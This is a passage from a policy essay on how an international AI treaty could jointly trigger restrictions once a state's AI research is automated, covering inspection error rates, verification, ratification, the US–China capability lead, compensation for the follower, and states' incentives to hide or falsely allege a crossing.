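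The European reading seems to fit the text better, since paragraph 11 requires only a notice from a participant, and the three European states plainly were participants. In practice, though, the voting rule stopped Russia and China from blocking the sanctions but couldn't make them carry the sanctions out.

Defiance of this kind would do more damage to an AI clause. Sanctions can still hurt Iran when two large countries ignore them, but if China or the United States ignored a joint rate limit, the other would be slowing down alone. The notice also left the parties too much to argue about afterwards. An AI treaty should name the states that may invoke the clause and any steps they must take first. It should also require an independent examination, because a government will find it harder to dismiss a detailed technical report than a rival's letter.

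### How often a finding would be wrong

An examination can also reach the wrong answer, and the consequences are greater when one finding activates the duties for every party. The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how accurate such assessments would be.

Suppose each assessment of a state that has not crossed has a 10% chance of falsely finding that it has, and that the errors are independent. With two such states, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Under individual activation, ten assessments would wrongly bind one state on average. Under joint activation, the average would be about 6.5, because any false finding binds all ten.

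Repeated assessments raise the chance of a false finding. If inspectors assessed two states every quarter, they would make eight assessments a year. If each independently had a 10% chance of producing a false finding, the probability of at least one that year would be 57%.

Suppose that 5% of the assessed states have crossed and that inspectors detect 80% of crossings. Out of 1,000 assessments, 50 would concern states that had crossed, and inspectors would detect 40 of them. They would also wrongly report 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 findings that a state had crossed, about 30%, would be correct. False findings would outnumber true ones, even though the inspectors are fairly accurate, because far more of the assessed states have not crossed.

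The obvious remedy is a second check. The table shows what happens if the duties begin only when two assessments agree.

| Procedure | Crossings detected | Findings that are correct | False activation, two states | False activation, ten states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 30% | 19% | 65% |
| Two independent checks | 64% | 77% | 2% | 10% |
| Two checks, the second repeating half of the first's false findings | 64% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
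| Sensitive first check, thorough second check | 90% | 76% | 3% | 14% |

Requiring two independent checks to agree makes a finding that a state has crossed much more reliable, but it misses more than a third of real crossings. As with combined indicators, much of this gain disappears if the checks' errors are not independent. The second team should therefore choose its own tests and, ideally, come from a different country.

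The last row assumes a first check that detects 95% of crossings but raises a false alarm 30% of the time. The second check also detects 95% but raises a false alarm only 5% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first's. This looks like the best design because it detects most real crossings without requiring inspectors to examine every state thoroughly. It is unclear whether anyone could build a second check that accurate.

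Requiring a credible notice before any assessment would help about as much as the second check. If inspectors assessed only states that showed warning signs, and 30% of those had crossed, a single check with the original error rates would be right 77% of the time. For a leading American company in late 2026, the starting probability might be higher. The 30% figure is therefore mainly a reason not to routinely test many states that are far from the milestone.

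Parties could estimate the real error rates before relying on them, for example by having inspectors assess companies at past dates when everyone agrees the companies had not crossed the milestone. Oil importers have long held similar rehearsals. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes regular exercises since 2002 in which delegates practise responding to a supply crisis. Rehearsals do not always settle whether a system will work, though. After a 1980 test of the oil-sharing system, GAO thought data errors cast doubt on whether it would work, while the US departments of Energy and Justice thought the test proved it would.

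### Duties during the second check

A second check takes time, and a leader could pull ahead while it is under way. Provisional duties could cover the interval. From the first finding, every party might have to preserve its records, admit inspectors and start no large new training runs. If the second check did not confirm the finding within 30 days, these duties would lapse.

In the example of two states with quarterly assessments, inspectors would make 0.8 false first findings a year on average. At 30 days each, these would cause about 24 days of unnecessary restraint a year. This would be a burden, particularly for a company with an expensive cluster of chips waiting for its next training run, but a small one compared with a freeze of several years started by a false finding. Both states would also stop together, so a false alarm would leave the gap between them roughly unchanged.

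A treaty could sensibly limit provisional duties to steps that the parties can easily reverse. Dismissing research staff or publishing a laboratory's methods would be hard to undo. Access for inspectors is only partly reversible, because inspectors will still know what they saw after a company ends their access.

### Showing enough, but not too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to hold back, yet such agreements are rare. In their account, monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information against it. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. The inspections that would reassure one side would leave the other dangerously exposed, so the two keep arming even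 though both would prefer a deal.

The argument was tested on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors looking for hidden weapons wanted access to the security services that also protected Saddam Hussein, and information about those services would have been valuable to anyone planning to attack him.

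The trade-off is probably harsher for an AI milestone. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who examines how far a company has automated its research may see the methods behind the automation. If the follower learned those methods, the inspection would help it catch up. Anthropic made its redactions because of the same worry, even though METR was not working for a foreign government. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their agreement might leak sensitive information.

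One response is to let inspectors see everything and report only whether the state has crossed. This protects the leader's methods as long as the inspectors keep quiet, but it gives the follower less reason to believe the answer. A Chinese official would have to accept years of restrictions based on a one-word finding from a body that had examined an American company in private. Including Chinese inspectors would make the answer more convincing but also increase the risk of leaks.

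Technology could make the choice easier. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that could show what kind of work the chips are doing, although inspectors would need continuous physical access at first. IFP recommends that government and industry form a consortium to develop verification tools, including a data centre built to be fully verifiable. Such tools could show how a company uses its computing power without revealing its code. They would help less with a milestone that depends on who makes the research decisions, because a chip running an experiment holds no record of whether a person or an AI system chose it.

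A treaty may work better with a slightly cruder milestone than researchers might like, if inspectors can check it with limited access and neither government would let the other verify a better one.

### Consenting in advance

A government that ratifies a joint activation clause accepts duties that may begin years later, triggered by events in another country and a finding it opposes. International law allows states to consent in advance in this way, and members of the oil agreement did so.

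The oil importers had a practical reason to make this consent legally binding. European countries had earlier made political commitments to hold emergency stocks and share oil, but according to the IEA's history, they did not fully meet the stockholding commitment and lacked the will to activate the sharing one. The IEA's founders expected sharing to look least attractive just when a member had to do it. A government under pressure from angry motorists would find it easier to give up oil if it could point to a treaty. Presumably a treaty would also make it easier for a government to tell its leading AI company to slow down.

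Advance consent works best when the duties are already specific. Under Article 61 of the oil agreement, the Board can apply existing obligations by majority vote, but creating new ones normally requires unanimity. If an AI treaty followed this rule and left its rate limit to be set after a state crossed the milestone, any party could veto the limit. Negotiators would therefore have to write the limit into the treaty, though it might be out of date by the time it applied. A formula, such as a fixed fraction of each state's pace in the previous year, might stay suitable for longer than a number.

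Ratification alone would not slow any company. The oil agreement directly bound only governments, so members needed national laws to enforce it against oil companies. In practice, they had to have the necessary powers before formally consenting. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, for example, gave ministers the powers to carry out the country's obligations.

An AI treaty would require similar preparation in every country. Governments would need legal authority, usable within days, to limit companies' research, demand their records and admit foreign inspectors. A legislature that began debating these powers after a finding would almost certainly be too late. American companies would probably challenge a stop order in court, so Congress would have to make clear in advance that an international body's finding was sufficient grounds for one.

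Later changes to the milestone could also fall outside the domestic laws that implement the treaty. GAO found that Congress wrote the American oil-sharing law assuming that no duty would arise below a 7% shortage. In December 1980 IEA members adopted an informal system for correcting smaller imbalances, and GAO questioned whether the law covered it. The State and Energy departments disputed GAO's description of what the members had agreed. Similarly, if Congress gave the president power to act when AI progress reached twice its earlier rate, the parties could not safely lower the milestone to one and a half times without going back to Congress. A broader law would avoid this, but legislators would have to approve duties they had not seen.

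The time between signature and ratification is another weak point. The oil importers began applying their agreement provisionally on the day they signed it, as far as their existing laws allowed, but it formally entered into force about 14 months later. Until a member gave its full consent, it could use conflicting national law as an excuse for not complying.

Fourteen months is a long time in AI, given how fast Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew in 2026. Provisional application would let inspections and data collection start early. But if a state crossed the milestone before ratification, a government without the necessary powers could lawfully leave its companies alone.

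Entry into force should also depend on which countries have consented. The oil agreement took effect once six states with 60% of the votes had consented, and other signatories joined as they completed their own procedures. If an AI treaty took effect this way for the United States while China was still considering ratification, an American crossing would bind only American companies. A joint clause would need to take effect for both countries on the same day.

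## Whether equal treatment survives a large capability lead

A rule that binds both countries on the same day is easiest to defend when neither knows which will reach the milestone first. Each could turn out to be the leader, which keeps its advantage, or the follower, which loses its chance to catch up, so each has reason to judge the rule by how well it works overall.

The political scientist Oran Young applied this reasoning to international agreements in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991). He describes a *veil of uncertainty*, which exists when people find it hard to predict how an institution will affect their interests over time. The term comes from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. It differs from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people do not know their own roles in society. American negotiators know which country they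 represent, but they may not know how a rule will affect it in ten years.

Brennan and Buchanan argued that this uncertainty grows as rules become more general and more permanent. A dairy farmer would probably oppose a cut in milk price supports but might favour a lasting ban on government interference with any price, because its net effect on the farm is much harder to predict. People who are unsure how a rule will affect them tend to choose rules whose worst outcomes they could accept.

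Joint activation at a single milestone applies once, to one technology, and perhaps soon, so it is neither very general nor very permanent. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at 2028. With about two years to go, a government that is several months behind already has a fair idea of whether it will be ahead or behind when the rule takes effect.

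The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that the veil explains much even about constitutions. In his blog post *Magna Carta Club*, he argues that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. A Chinese official could easily say the same about a freeze proposed while the United States was ahead.

Finus and Pintassilgo (2012), in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, note that several economic models had found that uncertainty could help environmental treaties succeed and that learning more could hurt them. AI treaties have the same problem, because the tests needed to verify a milestone also show which state is closest to it.

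### When a state would accept the rule

A simple model shows how much the lead matters. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are only illustrative. Let S be the shared safety gain and V the catch-up value. Compared with individual activation, joint activation is worth S + V to the state that crosses first and S − V to the state that crosses second. A state that puts its chance of crossing first at *p* can therefore expect

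*p*(S + V) + (1 − *p*)(S − V) = S − (1 − 2*p*)V

A state prefers joint activation when S is at least (1 − 2*p*)V, where *p* is its chance of being first. If S is 2 and V is 5, *p* must be at least 0.3, so two states that agree about the odds will both accept if each has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being first. If S were as large as V, even a state certain to come second would accept.

The two governments may not agree about the odds. Suppose Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of reaching the milestone first and Beijing thinks China has a 40% chance. Both would accept the treaty, although at least one must be too optimistic. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes how this kind of disagreement contributes to war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's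 chances at about even. Russia refused to compromise. In the treaty negotiations, mutual optimism would instead help the two sides reach an agreement, but the treaty might be fragile because one of them would eventually discover its mistake.

A longer lead makes the rule less attractive to the follower, because the follower is less likely to cross first and gives up more if it crosses second. The table assumes that V is proportional to the lead and equals 5 at eight months. It also assumes that the actual time between the two crossings follows a bell curve around the expected lead, with a standard deviation of six months.

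| Expected lead | Follower's chance of crossing first | V | S needed for the follower to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 months | 12% | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 8 months | 9% | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 14 months | 1% | 8.8 | 8.6 |

If S is 2, the follower accepts when the expected lead is at most about five months. If the future were harder to predict, with a standard deviation of 12 months, that limit would rise to about seven months.

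S might also be larger with a longer lead, because the follower would otherwise go unrestrained for longer. But in Gan's model, S is small for a short pause, so the follower may get little in return for V unless the pause is long.

V also depends on the duty. If the duty is a ceiling at the milestone or a rate limit that the follower already meets, V is zero and the follower has nothing to object to.

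The model gives equal weight to a gain of five and a loss of five. A government that fears falling permanently behind more than it values staying ahead would need better odds than these.

### When the alternative is no treaty

The condition above compares joint activation with individual activation, but the leader may never accept individual activation. If the alternative to joint activation is no agreement, the follower's position looks quite different.

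In the earlier two-state example, the leader ends up 16 units ahead without an agreement, eight units ahead under a joint freeze, and level with the follower under an individual freeze. If each state considers only its relative position, the follower prefers the individual freeze, then the joint freeze, then no agreement. The leader's order is the reverse, so the joint freeze is both states' second choice.

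Now let D be the benefit to each state of a joint freeze compared with no agreement, after subtracting the useful AI it would give up. Let W be the value of the extra lead that the freeze prevents. The expected benefit of signing is

D − (2*p* − 1)W

Under this comparison, the leader is the party that needs persuading. The freeze prevents eight units of widening, so if those units are worth 5, W is 5. A leader with a 91% chance of crossing first would sign only if D were at least 4.1. The follower, with its 9% chance, would sign even if D were somewhat negative, because the freeze would stop the leader from widening its lead.

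The follower might still refuse if it doubted that the gap would widen, perhaps because it expected to keep copying American work or to automate its own research soon afterwards. In the example, the gap would stop growing in month eight if automation then doubled the follower's pace too. China might also hope that the United States will slow down for its own reasons, which would give China the benefits of individual activation without a treaty. That hope is reasonable, but under the AI Futures Project's domestic plan China could not count on catching up.

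Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes the case for the leading state to keep advancing. It argues that tighter export controls and action against copying could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. China would then not have the capabilities that American companies released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would use the time to set the rules. Anthropic also argues that close competition discourages precautions, because it pressures companies to release models quickly and makes governments reluctant to regulate.

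The argument about precautions is reasonable, but it supports having a lead more than it supports continuing to race. A company two years ahead has time to stop and test its models. It gets no safety benefit from that time if it keeps going at full speed. A lead over China also doesn't make an American model controllable.

Anthropic adds that talks with China on AI safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. The model partly supports this, because China would have more reason to prefer a joint freeze to no treaty if it expected to fall much further behind. But a larger lead also raises V, so China would push harder for individual activation or compensation. In *The Study of International Regimes*, a survey of research on international agreements, Levy, Young and Zurn (1995) found little support for the theory that a dominant state is needed to create such agreements. They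 thought it worth exploring whether rough parity helps instead.

### How large the American lead is

Most estimates of the US lead over China in AI fall between about three and eight months. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses the seven-month figure and warns that states' incentives to join an agreement may be very sensitive to the size of the gap.

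In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Council thinks the real gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models.

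Other comparisons make the two countries look closer. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in performance, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A percentage is hard to convert into months, though, and a small difference in score may take a long time to close. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, as Axios notes in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), but Epoch AI's figure does not directly compare the two countries.

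The Axios article was about Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16. A day later, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 ranked third on one independent index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on which skill testers measure, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for automated AI research.

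These figures are also backward-looking. They estimate how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, but a state considering joint activation needs to know how long after the leader the follower would reach the milestone. The two periods are the same only if both countries advance at the same speed. If the gap were seven months and American developers had moved twice as fast as Chinese ones over that time, Chinese developers would need 14 months at their own pace to reach the current American level. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic makes this plausible, although Chinese developers may have sped up too.

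In the table's terms, a 14-month lead would leave the follower with almost no chance of reaching the milestone first. With a lead of seven or eight months, the follower would accept the clause only if S were unusually large or the future very uncertain. With a four-month lead, it would accept quite easily.

The gap in computing power suggests that the lead could last. Parrack estimated that the United States had about nine times as much as China. Anthropic cites a study that projects a ratio of roughly 11 to one if the United States tightens its restrictions. It also cites an analysis of company plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages cover only new chips from those two companies, so they leave out the American chips that Chinese developers use and Google's and Amazon's own chips. Anthropic has an interest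 in this debate because it wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, but the ratio it cites is close to Parrack's.

Computing power should matter more as research becomes automated, because automated researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. The follower would then have trouble matching the leader's pace even after it reached the milestone too.

### Copied outputs and stolen models

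China has ways to catch up that need fewer chips. One is *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It also says the laboratories use those models to speed up their own research. White House officials made similar accusations after the release of Kimi K3, according to the Center for American Progress, and in September the administration issued a security warning about distillation.

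Chinese companies can also get American chips despite the export controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. The controls do not cover this because they apply to the sale of chips, not their remote use.

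Stealing a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, would close the gap much more abruptly. The thief would get the finished model without training it, but would still need a lot of computing power to run it as a large team of researchers. IFP wants the US government to write security guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

Theft and copying can bring a follower close to the leader but are less likely to put it ahead, so they reduce V more than they raise the follower's chance of crossing first. If there were a 50% chance that theft would close the gap under either rule, the expected V at eight months would fall from 5 to 2.5, and the follower would need an S of about 2 instead of 4.1.

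This is a poor basis for a treaty, because China would accept the clause expecting to escape part of its effect, and the United States would discover that a freeze protected much less of its lead than it had thought. A freeze would also give China more reason to steal models, since it could no longer catch up through legitimate research. The clause should therefore forbid states from acquiring a model above their permitted level by any means, not just from training one.

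### Why the follower may doubt the leader's promise

Even a follower that likes the terms has to believe that the leader will keep them. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. Two states may both prefer an agreement to a costly conflict but fail to reach one, because one of them will later have good reason to break it and no higher authority can stop it.

The problem is most serious when power is about to shift. A rising state can promise moderation, but it can demand more once it is stronger. Its rival can foresee this and may act while it still has the strength. Fearon stresses that the declining state may do so even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

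German leaders had this fear about Russia before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for safety from a German and Austrian attack, but nobody could have held Russia to that promise once it grew stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause one by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition for this kind of breakdown. Let M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> be what the rising state and its rival could each secure by costly action on their own, and B the total value they have to divide. Leaving out a discount for future benefits, bargaining fails when

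M<sub>1</sub>(next period) − M<sub>1</sub>(now) > B − [M<sub>1</sub>(now) + M<sub>2</sub>(now)]

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by agreeing.

Suppose the total value to be divided is 100. Without an agreement, the leader could now secure 50 and the follower 40, so agreeing saves them 10. If automated research would raise the leader's figure to 75, the leader cannot credibly promise to leave the follower more than 25, because it could take 75 anyway. The follower can get 40 by acting now, so a promise of at most 25 is not enough.

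The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the leader's figure rose by five in each of five periods, and agreement still saved ten, no single shift would be large enough to make bargaining fail. Limiting the rate of AI progress could therefore make an agreement easier to keep. A freeze would help even more if it began before the leader's power had grown.

The weak point of joint activation is timing, because the United States would be promising today to slow down just when it would gain most by breaking that promise. China would have to stop on the same day and trust that American companies had stopped too. If inspectors needed as long as the 78 days that METR spent at Anthropic, much of the shift might be over before the duties began. This is another argument for an early milestone that triggers a mild duty, which would give the leader less to gain by breaking its promise.

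*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The size of that risk depends on how suddenly AI would change military power, which nobody knows. A follower could also respond less drastically, for example by refusing to sign the treaty or stepping up espionage.

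Experience with other agreements is more encouraging, since Levy and colleagues found that they often outlast the balance of power that produced them. The trade rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade survived the relative decline of American economic dominance from the 1970s. Several agreements between East and West kept working when relations deteriorated between 1979 and 1984. When influential officials in Washington and Moscow wanted policies that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty helped their domestic opponents resist.

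This may apply only partly to AI. Those changes took years, so governments had time to adjust, and few of the agreements required a country to give up a decisive advantage. Levy and colleagues also give the counterexample of Nazi Germany, which abandoned almost all of the Weimar Republic's international commitments.

### Compensating the follower

The follower could accept a larger lead if the treaty gave it something in return. Fearon suggests that a rising state can solve a commitment problem by transferring or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory once did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains. In the numerical example, a measure that kept the leader's later figure to 60 instead of 75 would let it credibly leave the follower 40. A promise of future payments would not be credible, because the leader could stop paying.

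*Shared safety research* is the area where equal treatment changes least. The Center for American Progress recommends that the United States and China both publish their latest work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and controlling models. It argues that better techniques give no lasting competitive advantage and that keeping them secret makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable model. It sees possible benefits even if only American companies publish, because Chinese developers might build the methods into models used around the world.

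Publication would raise S for both countries, but probably not enough for a follower eight months behind, which would need S to rise from 2 to 4.1. Some of the benefit would also be available without joint activation, and that part would give China no extra reason to prefer joint activation.

*Access to capable models* would offer the follower more. American companies could let Chinese hospitals, universities and businesses use their best models during the freeze, which would share the economic benefits without handing over the weights. But this access would also make it possible to distill the models. The leader could also cut off access in any dispute, so by Fearon's reasoning China should not value the promise highly. Giving China the weights of an older model would be more convincing because the United States could not take them back, but it would also permanently give up part of the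 lead.

*Security guarantees* are the easiest terms to offer but the hardest to believe. The United States could promise not to use its lead to threaten China, but Fearon's argument gives reason to doubt a promise of restraint from a state that expects to grow stronger. Chinese officials can also read *2028*, in which Anthropic looks forward to the leverage and military deterrence that a large lead would provide. Guarantees would be more credible if they included limits that inspectors could check, such as a ban on moving models above the milestone into military service.

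A *limited catch-up allowance* deals with V directly. The leader would freeze as soon as it reached the milestone, while the follower could advance by a set amount before freezing. At an eight-month lead, with S at 2 and V at 5, the follower would accept if it could close just over half the gap, or a little more than four of the eight units in the two-state example. The leader would still do better than under individual activation, where it would lose its whole lead.

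That calculation assumes the allowance leaves S unchanged, but S comes from restraining the follower early, and an allowance postpones that restraint. If S fell in the same proportion as V, no partial allowance would be enough. The allowance therefore works only if most of the danger comes late in the follower's approach to the milestone. This is plausible, and Gan's model assumes something similar. Negotiators would still need to keep the allowance well short of the milestone.

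A *fixed term* would reduce V by keeping the follower in second place for less time. Koremenos (2005) argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that a limited duration can insure states against an agreement turning out badly for them. In the paper's random sample of international agreements, states used limited durations more often when uncertainty was greater. The same expiry date could apply to both countries, but a short freeze would do less to reduce the danger.

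### How much inequality the clause can bear

Compensation can make the duties unequal without changing when they begin. A treaty could give model access and a catch-up allowance to whichever state is behind when the milestone is first reached. Formally, this treats the United States and China identically, because either could turn out to be behind. The law of the sea, among other agreements, also assigns duties by role, distinguishing the state where a ship is registered from the state whose port it enters. Levy and colleagues expect agreements of this kind to be harder to create but more robust once they exist.

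With a US lead of seven or eight months, though, everyone would understand "the state that is behind" to mean China. American legislators would probably see the allowance as a concession to China, however neutral the wording. One test is whether Washington would support the same provision if China were ahead. If it would not, the parties know whom the provision favors and are bargaining over an ordinary exchange of benefits. There is nothing wrong with that, but the equal wording no longer gives either side a reason to accept the terms.

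The allowance is incompatible with joint activation if it covers the whole gap, because the follower could then continue to the milestone, as it could under individual activation. A smaller allowance is a compromise between the two rules. The treaty's terms for model access and safety research can be much more generous before they cause this problem, as long as neither helps the follower automate its own research.

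Negotiators should probably set the size of the allowance before the milestone is close. A formula such as "half the measured gap, up to four months' progress" would still work if the lead changed after signature. The cap would limit how much the leader gives up as it pulls further ahead, but a follower 14 months behind would still bear most of its loss.

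## Incentives to hide, hasten or allege a crossing

The duties and the follower's compensation can start only after someone establishes that a state has crossed the milestone. The leader will usually know first. An honest report obliges it to slow down under either timing rule, but the rules differ in what happens to its rival.

### What an honest report costs

Take as a baseline a stop by both countries on the same day, before counting the shared safety gain S. Let G be the value to the leader of continuing unbound, after subtracting any extra danger it creates for itself. A leader that hides its crossing gains G over the baseline. If it reports under joint activation it gains S, because its rival comes under the duties early. If it reports under individual activation it loses the catch-up value V, because its rival carries on. The cost of reporting is the difference between hiding and reporting:

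Individual activation: G − (−V) = G + V

Joint activation: G − S

The leader hides a crossing when this loss exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty. Suppose V is 5, S is 2, and a hidden crossing has a 25% chance of discovery and a penalty of 20. The expected penalty is then 5.

| Rule | G | Cost of reporting | What the leader does | Chance of discovery needed for an honest report |
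|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual activation | 6 | 11 | Hides | 55% |
| Joint activation | 6 | 4 | Reports | 20% |
| Individual activation | 12 | 17 | Hides | 85% |
| Joint activation | 12 | 10 | Hides | 50% |

Joint activation reduces the leader's loss from reporting by S + V, which is 7 here, regardless of G. The leader therefore reports if G is at most 7. Under individual activation, it would hide the crossing for any positive G.

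G could easily be 12 if progress compounds, because each month without limits makes the following months more productive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so few people can check this finding.

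A milder duty lowers G again. In the two-state example, the leader advances two units a month after crossing, so a limit of one and a half takes away a quarter of its pace instead of all of it. If G falls in proportion, from 12 to 3, the leader reports. The limit does not restrain a follower that advances one unit a month, so S and V are both zero and the cost is 3 under either rule.

The penalty may be harder to control than the duty. Other states can threaten trade sanctions or the loss of treaty benefits, but a leading state that has spent a year pulling ahead in secret may have little to fear from them. The penalty could therefore shrink while G grows.

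The leader may also conceal its crossing only temporarily. If it does so for three months, it advances six units while the follower advances three, so a joint freeze then preserves a gap of 11 units instead of eight. The treaty could cancel this gain by letting the follower advance three more units before freezing, but that would only restore the original gap. Penalizing the leader would require a larger allowance, and the follower would reach the milestone itself if allowed two units beyond those three.

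The calculation treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a company will often know about a crossing before its government does. The company bears much of G, in lost sales and research, but only a small part of the national gains and losses. Suppose it values G at 6, and S and V at a fifth of their national values. It then loses 7 by reporting under individual activation and 5.6 under joint activation. Both losses exceed an expected penalty of 5, so it hides the crossing under either rule. Governments would need their own penalties to make companies report to them, whichever rule the treaty used.

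### Early announcements, false allegations and deliberate crossings

A leader can also report too soon. When G is smaller than S, the leader gains by reporting under joint activation, even if nobody would punish silence. A state could be in this position shortly before the milestone, when its research has not yet accelerated and its rival is catching up. If the follower advanced two units a month and the leader one, a freeze declared four months early would preserve an eight-unit lead that would otherwise shrink to four.

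The obvious safeguard against a false declaration is to have declarations trigger an examination instead of the treaty's duties. Inspectors would then apply the same standard of proof as they would to a rival's allegation. But they could not stop a leader from automating its research sooner to reach the milestone early. Their finding that it had crossed would be correct, and the clause would have hastened the event it was meant to make safer. A catch-up allowance for the follower would help because it reduces the lead that the leader can lock in.

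Research on commercial competition gives further reasons to announce early. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites earlier work in which firms disclose progress to signal their strength and commitment, or to make cautious competitors drop out. In the paper's own model, firms may keep an intermediate success secret, and knowledge spreads between them only if one succeeds shortly after the race begins. If states behaved similarly, an early milestone would produce more honest reports than a late one. The model supports this only weakly, because its firms are free to stay silent and a treaty would penalise silence.

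A state that is behind in AI research gains from falsely accusing the leader of reaching the milestone if the inspection reveals the leader's methods or interrupts an important training run. The accuser would learn much less about those methods if inspectors reported only whether the leader had reached the milestone. The treaty could also require the accuser to open its own laboratories to the same inspection and to forfeit a deposit if the allegation fails.

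The deposit has to be fairly small. Suppose the follower gains 5 from a confirmed crossing, because it stops the leader from extending its lead, and loses 1 from the provisional duties during the examination. Without a deposit, the follower will make an allegation if it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 20%. With a deposit of 2, which it loses if no crossing is confirmed, the chance has to be above 43%. This discourages guesswork, but it would also discourage a follower that has good reason to put the chance at 35%. Waiving the deposit when the accuser presents credible evidence, even if the allegation turns out to be wrong, would be a reasonable compromise.

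The follower could also cross the milestone on purpose. If the treaty counts only the share of research that AI leads, a follower can put mediocre models in charge of its research and bind the leader the next day. If it does this over two months, just before the leader would cross, and halves its own pace as a result, the gap grows from eight units to nine and both countries then freeze. If the leader instead crossed, hid the fact and continued for eight months, it would be 16 units ahead.

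A follower that expected the leader to hide would have a good defensive reason to cross first. But the clause would then reward it for giving control of its research to systems that were not ready. Requiring a minimum level of capability and a measured increase in the pace of progress would make this kind of crossing much harder, because a follower that met both requirements would have actually reached the milestone.

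Any state near the milestone has some reason to avoid measurement. A company might stop running a revealing test, keep poor records of who chose each experiment, or spread its research among subsidiaries. Its government could then truthfully say it had no evidence of a crossing. The treaty should set a schedule of tests and impose provisional duties when a result is overdue.

A state might instead keep its automation just below the milestone. As long as the measure tracks the danger, this is not really evasion, because the state has slowed down without a finding that it reached the milestone.

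### What Anthropic published and what METR read

The closest available evidence on reporting comes from a company with no treaty duty to report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than the doubling its early warning threshold requires. It also said it was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

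METR read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

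In its review of November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with the private central estimate but left readers with a firmer impression than the private version would have. These documents do not show why Anthropic chose that wording.

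If a treaty required states to report only whether they had crossed the threshold of two, a state with an estimate of 1.97 could answer no. That estimate is 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any current measurement of acceleration. States should have to report the estimate, its range and the method, so that rivals could see how close to two it was.

Outside confirmation also came late. METR published its opinion 113 days after July 15. In the two-state example, the gap would have grown by about 3.7 units in that time.

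Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research in its contents. There was good reason to revise the threshold, since METR had criticised the February report in May for overlooking the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A company is free to revise its own policy, but a treaty party that could revise the threshold between reports could postpone every party's duties.

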